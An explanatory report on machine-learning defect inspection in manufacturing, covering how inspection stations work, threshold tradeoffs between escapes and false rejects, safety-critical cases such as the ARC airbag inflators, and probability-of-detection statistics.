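# Machine-learning defect inspection in manufacturing: reliability, drift and maintenance

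## How a machine-learning inspection station works

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts and remove faulty ones before they leave the factory. Early systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as a limit on the number of dark pixels in one corner of the image. A machine-learning station replaces some or all of those rules with a model, a program trained on example images of the product. Drug makers use such stations to find particles in vials, and electronics firms use them to find bad solder joints on circuit boards.

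Some of these parts can injure people if they fail, so the share of faulty parts that the station misses matters for safety as well as commercially. That share can also change after installation, as lamps age or designers alter the product. Both problems arise from how the station normally works.

### One part, from trigger to log

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes the station that Bosch runs to inspect fuel injector needles in series production. The needle is a slim metal pin inside an engine's fuel injector, and a small flaw near its tip, where it seals, can put it outside its specification.

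A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the machinery, starts the cycle. A servo motor turns the needle in steps of 20 degrees, and at each of the 18 stops the PLC triggers two cameras, producing 36 images per needle. One camera points at the seat, the tip end with the sealing line, and the other at the shaft. Material that moves continuously needs a different trigger. For a carpet line, *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (Erkinov, 2026) proposes a shaft encoder, a sensor that tracks how far the carpet has moved, so that the cameras record each line of the image at the right moment and without blur.

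Lighting largely determines how well the rest of the station can work. Diffuse light shows stains and wrong shades, while light at a low angle casts shadows from holes and raised threads, so Erkinov's design uses both. Polished metal is harder to inspect because a reflection can hide a scratch at one angle and show it at another. Bosch's station uses 18 views to deal with this. The seat model found only 37% of the defects that people had marked in single test images, but the station caught every defective needle in a separate trial because one clear view was enough.

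The lens and camera fix the smallest visible flaw. Erkinov works from a rule of thumb of three pixels across the smallest defect of interest. A carpet four metres wide with half-millimetre defects then needs 3 × 4,000 / 0.5 = 24,000 pixels across, or three line cameras side by side. If a flaw is too small for the pixels available, it may leave no trace in the image, and no model can recover it. (The chance of catching a defect depends heavily on its size, and measuring that dependence is a subject in itself.)

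Software then prepares the image. In a pilot on Philips electric shavers, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, 2026) isolated the shaver body from the background so that background changes cannot affect the result. Bosch shrinks its shaft images to 224 × 224 pixels. This does no harm when the fault is a bent needle, but a scratch four pixels wide in the original would become less than one pixel wide.

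The model turns the prepared image into a score, and a part fails if its score is above a threshold that engineers set beforehand. A station often has several thresholds. Bosch's seat model gives each suspected defect a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards any below 0.50. In the shaft inspection, a needle fails if at least three of its 18 images are classified as bad.

The verdict must reach the PLC in time for it to have a rejected part pushed, blown or lifted off the line. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a pharmaceutical line where the software has 500 milliseconds between one set of images and the next. The shaver pipeline takes between half a second and one second per unit, depending on the model. Finally, the station writes a record. Bosch's record contains the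 defect categories and one representative image, so an engineer can later find out why a needle failed.

### Where fixed rules gave out, and where they stayed

Hand-written rules measure features such as edges, brightness and texture, and compare them with limits. They work well when the product is uniform and the defect is simple. Ferrari and colleagues explain that such rules failed on liquid-filled plastic vials because handling the vials stirs up bubbles, and a simple rule cannot reliably tell a moving bubble from a foreign particle. An engineer can add more limits, but each one makes the program more specific to one product and one camera position. Erkinov describes a similar problem in fabric inspection, where methods that worked on regular textures needed fresh tuning for every patterned carpet.

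A trained model copes better with this kind of variation because its training images contain it, but it doesn't separate the flaws that matter from those that don't. The Bosch trial shows this clearly because Krishnaraj and Chopade kept the models and their outputs fixed and changed only the steps that followed. They tested 380 needles, 276 good and 104 defective. When a single detection was enough to reject a needle, the station caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 159 of the good ones (57.6%).

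They then applied ten written rules to the models' output before the station accepted or rejected a needle. The rules came from Bosch's existing quality standards, with millimetres converted to pixels using a calibration target. One rule ignores any mark of 8 × 8 pixels or less. Another allows a grinding mark of up to 40 × 30 pixels in the lower part of the seat. The sealing line may have one small mark, but two in the same image cause the needle to be rejected. With all ten rules, false rejects fell from 159 needles to 30 (10.9%), and the station still caught all 104 defective needles. The rules on type, size and location alone cut false rejects to 40.

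Fixed rules are therefore still used at the end of the chain, to check whether a known kind of mark breaks a written limit. A rule that discards small marks will also discard a small dangerous one, and limits in pixels hold only while the camera stays where it was at calibration. The perfect catch rate does not rule out occasional misses, since a station that missed 2% of defects would still catch 104 in a row about one time in eight.

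### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most stations use one of two kinds of trained model. A classifier learns from images that people have labelled as good or defective, often with the type of defect. Bosch's shaft model, for example, is a classifier trained on 5,983 images of good needles and 363 of bad ones. An anomaly detector learns from good parts only and scores how much a new part differs from them.

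Defect images for the classifier are scarce because a well-run process makes few defects, and the rarest types hardly turn up at all. The images that Bosch collected to train and test its seat model included 1,099 of delamination but only 27 of grinding at the neck. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had 10 to 15 real images per defect type for their shaver classifier, so they generated hundreds of synthetic ones. In a test with three defect types, the best version correctly classified 20 of 24 real images (83%), but 24 images are too few to conclude much.

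The deeper limitation of a classifier is that it can only sort images into the classes it was trained on. *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset paper on industrial defects, calls this a closed-set method. A new kind of defect has no class of its own, so the model may well classify the part as good, and may do so with high confidence.

An anomaly detector has no list of defects to fall outside. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) describes training on good parts as the mainstream research direction of recent years. The vial system of Ferrari and colleagues shows one way it can work. They photographed 782 strips of five good vials many times over and cut the pictures into 2.8 million small patches. On these they trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a compact code and then rebuilds the image from the code.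 Because it has practised only on good vials, it should rebuild a particle badly. The score is

score = 1 − SSIM(original, rebuilt image),

where SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical images and lower the more they differ. If one patch scores above the threshold, the whole strip fails. Other detectors skip the rebuilding and measure how far an image's numerical features lie from those of good parts.

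This design tends to miss defects that barely change the image. Autoencoders tend to copy their input, including small flaws, and a flaw that the network copies accurately adds almost nothing to the score. Ferrari and colleagues cover parts of the training images with artificial noise to discourage this. An alarm on a part labelled good can be correct. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), the detector often marked subtle defects on sensors that people had labelled good.

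Anomaly detectors also flag harmless changes, such as a new surface finish, and they do not identify the type of defect. The type matters because the maintenance crew has to check different machines for a misplaced print and a dust speck. The shaver pipeline therefore uses both designs in sequence. An anomaly detector picks out the suspect units, a classifier names the defect, and a person examines the units on which the classifier is unsure. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues have not yet tested the whole pipeline.

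A system trained only on good parts still needs defective ones to set its threshold. Vendors can obscure this. In Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* (2026), an author from the inspection vendor SwitchOn advertises a system that goes live in about 45 minutes with some 200 images of good product and no defect images at any stage, but later says that engineers set the threshold using good parts and "seeded-defect samples". Ferrari and colleagues likewise tuned their threshold on a mix of good and defective vials, which they kept out of the final test.

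### Escapes, false rejects and the threshold

Each inspection has one of four outcomes. The station may reject a defective part (a defect caught) or accept it (an escape). It may accept a good part, which is the ordinary case, or reject it (a false reject).

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a plant that makes 20,000 laser-welded parts a day. One in 200 has a defective weld, or 100 parts a day. The plant's inspection station catches 98% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones.

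| | Station rejects | Station accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 defective parts | 98 caught | 2 escapes |
| 19,900 good parts | 199 false rejects | 19,701 accepted |

Each day, two bad welds leave the plant and 297 parts go into the reject bin. Two thirds of the rejected parts are good, even though the station rejects only one good part in a hundred, because good parts outnumber bad ones 199 to 1. At the 10.9% false-reject rate that Bosch reached with its rules, this plant would reject about 2,160 good parts a day.

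The same imbalance makes "accuracy", the share of all decisions that are right, a poor guide. The example station is right 99.0% of the time, but a station that accepted every part would be right 99.5% of the time and let all 100 defects through. SwitchOn's advertised figure is also about 99.5%, and readers can't judge escapes from it without knowing the number of defects in the stream.

A 98% catch rate looks demanding next to the defect-detection accuracy of about 85% that *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports for a robot-and-camera cell in the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory. If that figure were the share of defects caught, the weld plant would miss 15 defects a day at the same rate.

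Engineers can shift the balance by moving the threshold, without changing the model. Suppose the scores of good welds and defective welds each follow a bell curve of the same width. The 98% and 1% rates then put the centers of the two curves 4.38 standard deviations apart, which is enough to calculate the effect of any other threshold.

| Threshold | Defects caught | Escapes a day | False rejects a day |
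|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 90.1% | about 10 | about 20 |
| As in the example | 98% | 2 | 199 |
| Lowered | 99.5% | 0.5 | about 710 |
| Lowered further | 99.9% | 0.1 | about 1,960 |

Going from two escapes a day to one every ten days means rejecting about 1,760 more good parts a day, which someone must scrap or re-inspect. Real scores don't follow bell curves this neatly. If a few defects look almost exactly like good welds, the escape rates in the bottom rows of the table may be unachievable at any practical threshold, and only better lighting, a sharper image or a better model will help.

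False rejects are also easier to see than escapes. They stay in the reject bin, where the production manager will count them, whereas the two escapes have already left the plant. A plant that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints from the line will therefore tend to raise it, towards the top row of the table.

### How common these stations are

The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* reports that 10.6% of manufacturers in the European Union used some form of AI in 2024, but only 2.7% used it for image recognition, the category that includes camera inspection. Use of any AI was more common in pharmaceuticals (26%) and electronics (25%) than in food processing (7%). The figures come from Eurostat's survey of firms with ten or more employees. They count firms, so a car maker with hundreds of inspection stations has the same weight as a workshop with none.

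These figures are also probably too low by now. Across all sectors, the share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). If image recognition in manufacturing grew at the same pace, about 4% of firms would have used it in 2025.

Vendors report much higher numbers. In a survey by Cognex, which sells machine-vision equipment, 57% of more than 500 manufacturers, equipment makers and system integrators said they already used AI in machine vision, according to BriefGlance's *Cognex Report* (2026). Most of Cognex's respondents already have cameras on their lines, while Eurostat's sample includes the many small firms that have none. Both figures can be right, but Eurostat's is the better guide to manufacturing as a whole.

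## When a missed defect is a safety matter

The two bad welds that leave the example plant each day may lead to a refund if they hold decorative badges, or to a broken leg if they hold seat frames. An inspection is safety-critical for a given defect when a part with that defect can injure someone in use and no later step reliably stops the part first. The label applies to each defect separately because one station often checks for several. The camera that checks the seat-frame weld may also reject parts for a discoloured seam, but only the weld check is safety-critical.

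Checks for stains, wrong shades and crooked prints are ordinary quality control, which limits costs and protects appearance. The plant pays for both returns and scrapped parts, so it can set the threshold for these defects by comparing the two costs. When a safety-critical defect is missed, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the threshold.

Functional safety is different again. It covers the control systems that keep a machine from hurting people near it, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses the beam. If the curtain fails, a worker gets hurt on the spot. An escape hurts someone far from the plant, perhaps 15 years later, and a perfect light curtain does nothing to prevent it. (Legal definitions of a safety component follow their own rules and may not match either idea.)

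### From a miss rate to a rate of harm

The case for treating a miss rate as a safety figure rests on three premises. The defect can injure someone, the process makes it at a rate worth worrying about, and no later check reliably stops it. If all three hold, the miss rate helps to set the number of people hurt:

H = N × p × m × r × h

H is the expected number of injuries from a year's production, N is the number of parts made, p is the share that are defective, and m is the share of defective parts that the station misses. Of those missed parts, r is the share that later checks also miss, and h is the chance that a defective part in use injures someone.

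The weld plant makes 5 million parts in a year of 250 working days. One in 200 is defective, which gives 25,000 bad welds a year. The inspection station misses 2% of them, or 500. Suppose one bad weld in 1,000 injures someone. The plant may or may not also have a load test at the end of the line, which would catch 90% of the bad welds the station misses.

| Case | Bad welds reaching customers a year | Injuries per year of production |
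|---|---|---|
| No load test | 500 | 0.5 |
| Load test | 50 | 0.05 |
| Load test, but the miss rate rises to 10% | 250 | 0.25 |
| Load test, 2% miss rate, half as many bad welds made | 25 | 0.025 |

The second row corresponds to one injury every 20 years of production, and the third row to one every four years. Engineers seldom know h to within a factor of ten, so these absolute numbers are not very reliable. The ratios are more reliable, because a fivefold rise in the miss rate produces a fivefold rise in injuries whatever h is, provided the later test still catches the same share of defects.

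The argument fails if any factor is close to zero. If every bad weld leaks and the next machine pressure-tests every part, r is close to zero and a missed weld only wastes some work. If the process makes one bad weld a year, a 2% miss rate lets a bad weld through once every 50 years on average.

### The ARC airbag inflators

The best-documented example of a missing inspection and its consequences involves car airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill the bags with gas in a crash. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set out its case against inflators designed by the supplier ARC Automotive in a *Supplemental Initial Decision* (2024).

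ARC joined the parts of the canister by friction welding, in which a machine spins one piece against another until the metal melts and then presses them together. The process leaves beads of waste metal called weld flash. The gas can escape only through a hole at the top of a hollow post in the middle of the canister. If loose flash blocks that hole when the airbag fires, the pressure rises until the canister bursts, and the post typically snaps in two and flies into the car. A poorly bonded weld can also burst.

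NHTSA counted seven such ruptures in the United States between January 2009 and March 2023, each of which injured someone. In August 2021, another vehicle struck a Michigan driver's car, and pieces of the post hit her in the neck and killed her. Four more inflators ruptured abroad, and one of these killed a driver in Canada in 2016. Six of the seven American ruptures showed signs of excess pressure. The other, in Pennsylvania in 2017, appeared to come from a failed weld.

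ARC tested its inflators by firing samples at the beginning, middle and end of each shift, and it quarantined the whole lot if one failed. It reported 34 ruptures in these tests, and NHTSA tied at least 23 of them to the same two causes as the ruptures on the road. Yet some inflators from lots that passed the tests later burst in cars. Sampling was unlikely to prevent this, because if one inflator in 1,000 in a lot would burst, three test firings would find nothing 99.7% of the time.

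In August 2017 ARC began to add an automated borescope, a camera probe that looks inside the post after the last weld and checks for debris. ARC rejects any inflator with more debris than its specification allows. By June 2018 the check was running on every line that made these inflators, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 of them. NHTSA does not mention machine learning in its description, and a hand-written rule can enforce a fixed limit on debris. The case is therefore evidence about automated inspection in general, not about the performance of trained models.

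NHTSA's suspect group covers inflators that ARC and its licensee Delphi made from 2000 until the borescope check was fully in place. The group includes about 51 million inflators in some 49 million vehicles, slightly below an earlier count of 52 million inflators. NHTSA chose that cutoff because it knew of no rupture on the road among inflators that had passed the borescope check.

That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds. NHTSA estimated that 1,349,802 of the suspect inflators had fired in crashes, and seven ruptured, a rate of one in 192,829. At that rate, about 578,000 inspected inflators would have to fire without a rupture to give 95% confidence that they were safer. The entire suspect group took more than two decades to reach 1.35 million firings, so the newer, inspected group had probably not come close to 578,000 by 2024. The borescope also looks for debris, while the Pennsylvania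 rupture and at least six of the test ruptures pointed to the weld itself. The physical reasoning for the check is good, but there isn't yet enough road data to confirm that it works.

### What ARC and the carmakers disputed

NHTSA asked ARC for a recall in April 2023. ARC refused, calling the seven ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" that recalls of individual lots had already dealt with. It also wanted the rupture rate calculated over every inflator made, which would give one in about 7.3 million.

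NHTSA has the stronger argument about the rate. Firings are the right denominator because an inflator that has never fired gives no evidence about whether it would burst. The estimate is still rough. With only seven events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 94,000 to one in 480,000. After each lot recall, another inflator from outside the recalled group eventually burst. The ruptures involved different plants, years and carmakers, but the inflators shared a welding process.

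Several carmakers pointed out that nobody had found a definitive root cause. NHTSA answered that US law doesn't require one, and that the severity of a rupture and the lack of any warning make even a very small risk unreasonable. ARC itself had scored a rupture of this kind ten out of ten for severity in its failure analysis.

Other commenters cited a programme that collected 918 old inflators from salvage yards and fired them all without a rupture. If NHTSA's rupture rate is right, a test of that size would produce no ruptures more than 99% of the time, so the result favours neither side. The programme did find debris around the exit hole in seven inflators, all of which fired normally.

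The case is unresolved. On 18 December 2024 NHTSA said it needed to investigate further, and Fortune (2024) reported that the agency would send new questions to ARC, the carmakers and the firms that assemble airbag modules. General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen had opposed the recall, according to NOLN's *Following Automaker Outcry, NHTSA Delays Recall of Deadly Airbag Inflators* (2024), and the agency wanted to know more about the technical differences between inflators. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026) described the matter as still pending, and news coverage up to late November 2026 reported no ruling. The recall order in Sidley's title, from April 2026, concerns illegally imported replacement inflators from a different manufacturer.

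### Should safety depend on inspection at all?

Quality managers have long objected to this approach. The statistician W. Edwards Deming urged companies to build quality into the process instead of depending on inspection for it. On this view, a plant that worries about its miss rate has already made a mistake and should instead ask why it makes bad welds.

In the formula, p and m count equally, so halving the defect rate reduces the risk as much as halving the miss rate. Fixing the process can also remove defects that no camera is looking for, and it keeps working when a lamp fades. ARC's later design follows this logic. In a 2020 patent application, the company described an inflator that avoids making two welds at once, which lowers p by leaving fewer weld particles, and that vents excess pressure without bursting, which lowers h.

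But the same case shows the danger of relying on the process alone. ARC said it had already upgraded welding equipment and tightened tolerances by 2017, yet the borescope went on to reject nearly 200,000 inflators. ARC made roughly 40 million of the suspect inflators in about 18 years. If output stayed near that rate, the borescope rejected something like 1% or 2% of production. Since only about one firing in 193,000 ended in a rupture, perhaps one debris-laden inflator in two or three thousand would burst when fired. Before the borescope, ARC had no comparable way to find the debris, so its miss rate for this defect was close to 100%.

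Inspection also shows how well the process is working. NHTSA used the borescope's reject count to argue that the older, uninspected inflators must contain debris too, since ARC had made them with the same kind of weld. Without that count, nobody would have had a good estimate of p. A plant should try to make its safety-critical defects rare, still inspect for them, and treat each reject as evidence about the process.

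### Checks that fail together

The factor r is where safety arguments most often go wrong. Suppose the weld plant adds a second camera station that also misses 2% of defects. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and announce that only 0.04% of defects get past both. The correct expression is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last term is 2% only if the two stations fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that 1% of bad welds have a flaw under the surface that no camera can see, and that the stations' remaining misses are independent.

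| Relation between the two stations | Defects missed by both | Escapes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| 1% of defects invisible to both | about 1.01% | about 1 |
| Second station misses whatever the first misses | 2% | 2 |

If two inspection stations both miss the same one defect in a hundred, their combined miss rate is 25 times as high as multiplying their separate miss rates suggests. Stations may miss the same defects because they use the same type of lamp, because the same people labelled their training images, or because some flaws are small and faint. Bosch takes 18 views of each needle tip with one camera, so a dirty lens would spoil all of them.

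In its analysis of an airbag inflator that ruptured in New Mexico in 2014, ARC thought it unlikely that something inside the inflator had blocked the exit hole. The factory had filled the inflator with gas through that same hole, test firings from its lot had been normal, and the hole was the right size. NHTSA replied that all three were true of every inflator that had ruptured in the United States. This is probably because loose flash can lie clear of the hole until the airbag fires. Filling the inflator and measuring the hole would both miss it, and the test firings used other inflators.

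A second check adds most when it works on a different physical principle. A load test, for example, can break a weld with a hidden flaw that two cameras would pass. The plant should still measure r by taking defective parts that the first station missed and running them through the second, because the flaws one check misses tend to be small and therefore harder for any method to detect.

### Fibres in an injected drug

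Injectable drugs raise the same question, but the evidence about harm is much poorer. *FDA cites drugmakers and testing lab for CGMP violations* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to Amneal Pharmaceuticals about ropivacaine, a local anaesthetic the firm sells in plastic bags. In 2024 two batches exceeded Amneal's limits at visual inspection, mostly because of white fibres from the bags. Amneal inspected the batches again, wrote a risk assessment and released them.

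The FDA called that assessment inadequate because doctors can inject the drug into the epidural space, next to the membranes around the spinal cord. It warned of inflammation, abscesses, meningitis and, in some cases, permanent nerve injury. Al-Faruque mentions no patient whom the fibres had harmed, so h rests here on medical reasoning and may never have firmer support. Investigators can trace a piece of an inflator in a driver's neck to a factory, but a spinal infection after an epidural has many possible causes, and few doctors would think of a fibre. A lack of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

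The third premise is also doubtful here. A nurse may notice a fibre before hanging the bag, but she is looking for the same thing as the factory's inspectors and will tend to miss the same faint fibres. Amneal's additional visual inspection had the same weakness, because it repeated a kind of check the batches had already been through.

Amneal kept buying the bags and raised the number of defective ones it would accept, which the FDA also condemned. Once the limit rises, bags that would have failed count as good, so the recorded miss rate stays the same while more fibres reach patients. In the harm formula, p and m therefore have to refer to the flaw that can injure, regardless of what the current specification allows.

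### A scratch that may be a crack

Some marks can't be classified from an image. A scratch on a weld is often harmless, while a crack can grow under load until the part breaks, and the two may look identical from above. If the plant sees 40 such marks a day and one in 100 is a crack, accepting them all adds an average of 0.4 escapes a day to the current two. That raises the rate of harm by a fifth, assuming cracks are as dangerous as other bad welds.

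The rise won't show up in the station's test results. If the people who labelled the test images called these marks scratches, accepting them counts as correct. Until another method, such as ultrasound or a dye that seeps into cracks, has shown which marks are shallow, the plant should count the doubtful ones as defects. That would add 40 parts to the 297 it already rejects each day, nearly all of them sound. Sending only those 40 to the slower test would cost much less than scrapping them.

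### False rejects and drug shortages

The formula counts only the harm from missed defects, which is reasonable when rejecting a part costs only money. It is inadequate when the product is a medicine that patients can't get elsewhere, because rejecting it can also harm them.

A hypothetical plant fills a million vials a month, of which 1,000 contain a particle. With the weld station's 98% catch rate and 1% false-reject rate, 20 bad vials escape and the plant discards about 10,000 good ones. Lowering the threshold to catch 99.9%, with the false-reject rate that accompanied that catch rate in the weld example, lets one bad vial escape but discards about 98,000 good ones. If one bad vial in 1,000 injures a patient, the change prevents 0.019 injuries a month and removes about 88,000 more doses from the supply. It does more harm than good if more than about one missing dose in 4.7 million injures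 a patient as badly.

The stricter threshold is the better choice when stocks are ample and there are several suppliers, because missing doses then injure almost nobody, but it may well be the worse choice in a shortage. The same reasoning applies to airbags. NHTSA estimates that they saved more than 50,000 American lives between 1987 and 2017, so switching off the airbags in 49 million cars while replacements were on order would almost certainly kill more people than the ruptures do.

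A plant with a poor supplier can always claim that its product is too badly needed to reject, and it has a financial interest in believing this. Someone outside the plant, who can see the national stock and set an end date, should therefore decide whether to accept more missed defects during a shortage. In the meantime, the plant would do better to inspect its rejected vials a second time, using people or a different method. This can recover many of the wrongly rejected vials without changing the threshold for the rest.

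## Probability of detection and the number of test defects needed

The harm formula uses a single miss rate, such as the weld station's 2%, which is an average over the defects the process makes. Suppose 89 of the plant's 100 daily bad welds have a 2 mm gap, and the station catches 99% of those. The other 11 have a 1 mm gap, and it catches 90% of those. It misses about 0.9 + 1.1 = 2 a day. If a worn welding head later makes half of the 100 gaps 1 mm long, the station will miss 5.5 a day, even though its camera, model and threshold haven't changed.

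The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection catches a defect that is present, and a POD curve plots this chance against defect size. The idea comes from non-destructive testing, which uses ultrasound, X-rays or similar methods to examine parts without damaging them. Ward Rummel developed it in 1972 for the US aerospace industry, where a crack of about 6 mm could be critical in an airframe, according to the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing's *2022 Technique Validation and Standards Workshop Report* (2022).

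### Fitting the curve

A POD study starts with a set of defects of known size. The engineers run each one through the inspection and record a hit or a miss. They could then sort the defects into size groups and work out the share caught in each, but narrow groups contain too few defects and wide ones blur the sizes together, as Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* explains. The usual method fits one smooth S-shaped curve to all the results. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is the handbook behind it, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), from the standards body ASTM, sets out the steps. The most common form is the logistic model:

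ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(a)

Here a is the defect size, b₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and b₀ shifts it towards smaller or larger sizes. For any pair of b₀ and b₁, the software multiplies together the POD of every defect the station detected and 1 − POD of every defect it missed. It keeps the pair that gives the largest product, because those values make the observed results most probable.

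Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, did this for a neural network that marks cracks in photographs. From 239 photographs of cracks of known length they obtained b₀ = −1.890 and b₁ = 0.858, with length in millimetres. The curve gives a POD of 52% for a 10 mm crack and 89% for a 100 mm crack. It reaches 90% at

a₉₀ = exp((ln 9 + 1.890) / 0.858) ≈ 117 mm

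Another 239 photographs would give a somewhat different a₉₀, so engineers quote a₉₀/₉₅, a deliberately pessimistic figure. They draw a lower 95% confidence bound under the fitted curve and read off the defect size at which the bound reaches 90%. ASTM stresses that the POD in a₉₀/₉₅ is still 90%. The 95% describes the method. If engineers repeated the study many times, a₉₀/₉₅ would be larger than the true a₉₀ in 95% of the repeats.

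The fit fails if the station catches every defect, or if it catches every defect above some size and none below it. Estimating the slope requires hits and misses that overlap in size. This failure can easily happen with a good station, and the remedy is a test set with more defects near the station's detection limit.

The plant should compare a₉₀/₉₅ with the smallest defect that can injure someone. An article from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) points out that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss. Sales brochures usually give the smallest flaw the system can find instead. Even a favourable a₉₀/₉₅ allows the station to miss one in ten defects of that size. Aircraft operators can accept this because they inspect again later, when a missed crack has grown. A part on a production line usually passes the camera once, so a manufacturer may need to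 show a detection probability of 99% or more at the dangerous size.

### Accuracy, F1 and the model's own confidence

Machine-learning developers rarely report POD. They tend to report accuracy, on which a station that accepted every weld would score 99.5%. Many prefer the F1 score for this reason. It combines recall, the share of defective parts that the station rejects, with precision, the share of rejected parts that are defective:

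F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + escapes + false rejects)

The weld station's four thresholds show how both measures behave.

| Threshold | Defects caught | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every part | 0% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Raised | 90.1% | 99.85% | 0.86 |
| As in the example | 98% | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| Lowered | 99.5% | 96.4% | 0.22 |
| Lowered further | 99.9% | 90.2% | 0.09 |

The station that accepts everything scores poorly on F1. But among the four real settings, both measures are best at the raised threshold, where ten bad welds leave the plant each day instead of two. F1 weights escapes and false rejects equally, and false rejects are far more common, so tuning a safety-critical station for the best F1 will tend to make it less safe.

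F1 also depends on the proportion of defective parts in the test set. The example station would score 0.98 on a test set of 100 good and 100 defective welds, but 0.49 on the production line. POD at a given size and the false-reject rate are the same in both settings, so a plant can apply the values measured in a test to production.

Tests on nuclear pipe welds for the US nuclear regulator show how badly accuracy can mislead. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, included a laboratory network trained on ultrasonic images of saw cuts in a steel plate. It classified all 480 test images from a pipe with real cracks as sound. Its accuracy was still 73%, even though it missed all 128 flawed images.

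Studies of anomaly detectors often use another summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. A station has to have one. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.974 on real production defects. With a threshold aimed at no more than 10% false rejects, it caught on average only 70.7% of 33 tiny point defects. Deng repeated the test three times, changing only which good images the detector learned from and which ones set the threshold. The catch rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the AUROC moved by about 0.006. (The AUROC covered larger defects as well, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.)

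The model's confidence is a score for one image, whereas the 95% in a₉₀/₉₅ expresses how far the engineers can trust the test. The model's score need not match how often it is right. Kompanets and colleagues counted a crack as found whenever the network gave it a confidence above 0.01, because people can discard false marks but can't recover a crack that nobody flagged. At that setting, the network missed 10% of the cracks and made false marks in 20% of the images.

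### How many defects a claim needs

A plant may want to show that its station catches at least 90% of one type of defect at one size. It runs n such defects through the station, and the station catches them all. If the true POD were only 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9 × 0.9 × … = 0.9ⁿ. Once that chance is 5% or less, a station at 90% or below would have needed unusual luck to pass, and the plant can claim more than 90% with 95% confidence. For any POD, the condition is

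PODⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(POD)

Dividing by ln(POD) reverses the inequality because ln(POD) is negative. For a POD of 90%, the result is 2.996 / 0.1054 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 defects. The table also shows how many defects are needed if the station misses one or two, using the same reasoning with the binomial formula.

| POD to show, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
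|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of defects needed for a test with no misses is three divided by the miss rate that the plant wants to rule out. NASA uses a 29-defect version of this test for flaws in its hardware. By the same arithmetic, Deng calculates that a plant needs to test 299 good parts without a false reject to show a false-reject rate of at most 1%.

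A station that catches 298 of 299 defects has shown a POD of only 98.4% at 95% confidence, and the plant would need another 174 defects, all caught, to reach the 473 in the table. Even then, the test is slightly too lenient if the plant decides to extend it only after seeing the miss, because a station with a true POD of 99% has a 7.6% chance of passing one stage or the other, instead of 5%. The plant should therefore set the number of defects and the permitted misses in advance. Correcting the fault and rerunning the same 299 defects is worse, since the engineers have now adjusted the station to them.

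Good stations can also fail these tests. The example station, which catches 98% of defects, would miss at least one of 29 defects, and so fail the test for 90% detection, 44% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the 299-defect test, a station must miss no more than about one defect in 2,800. A plant that can obtain more test defects does better to plan a larger test that permits one or two misses, which gives a good station a better chance of passing with the same protection against accepting a bad one.

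The formula assumes that the defects are independent examples of the kind the line will produce, so twenty-nine photographs of one scratch count as one defect. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) had five people examine X-ray images of 105 simulated weld cracks twice each, which produced 1,050 readings. The results varied more between cracks than between inspectors or between one person's two readings of the same crack. More readings of the same cracks would therefore have added much less information than more cracks.

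The plant also cannot pool its defect types. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, quote a calculation by the European nuclear inspection network ENIQ that it takes 59 defects without a miss to demonstrate 95% POD, and that inspectors would have to repeat this for each type. The 104 defective needles that Bosch's station caught show a POD of at least 97% for that mixture, but they show much less about any one rare type within it.

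These numbers are hard to reach when defects are rare. The weld plant makes 100 bad welds a day and could in principle collect 2,995 in a month. A plant of the same size with one defective part in 100,000 gets one defect every five working days, so it would need six years to collect 299 and 60 years to collect 2,995. It has to make defects on purpose or simulate them, and then show that they resemble real ones.

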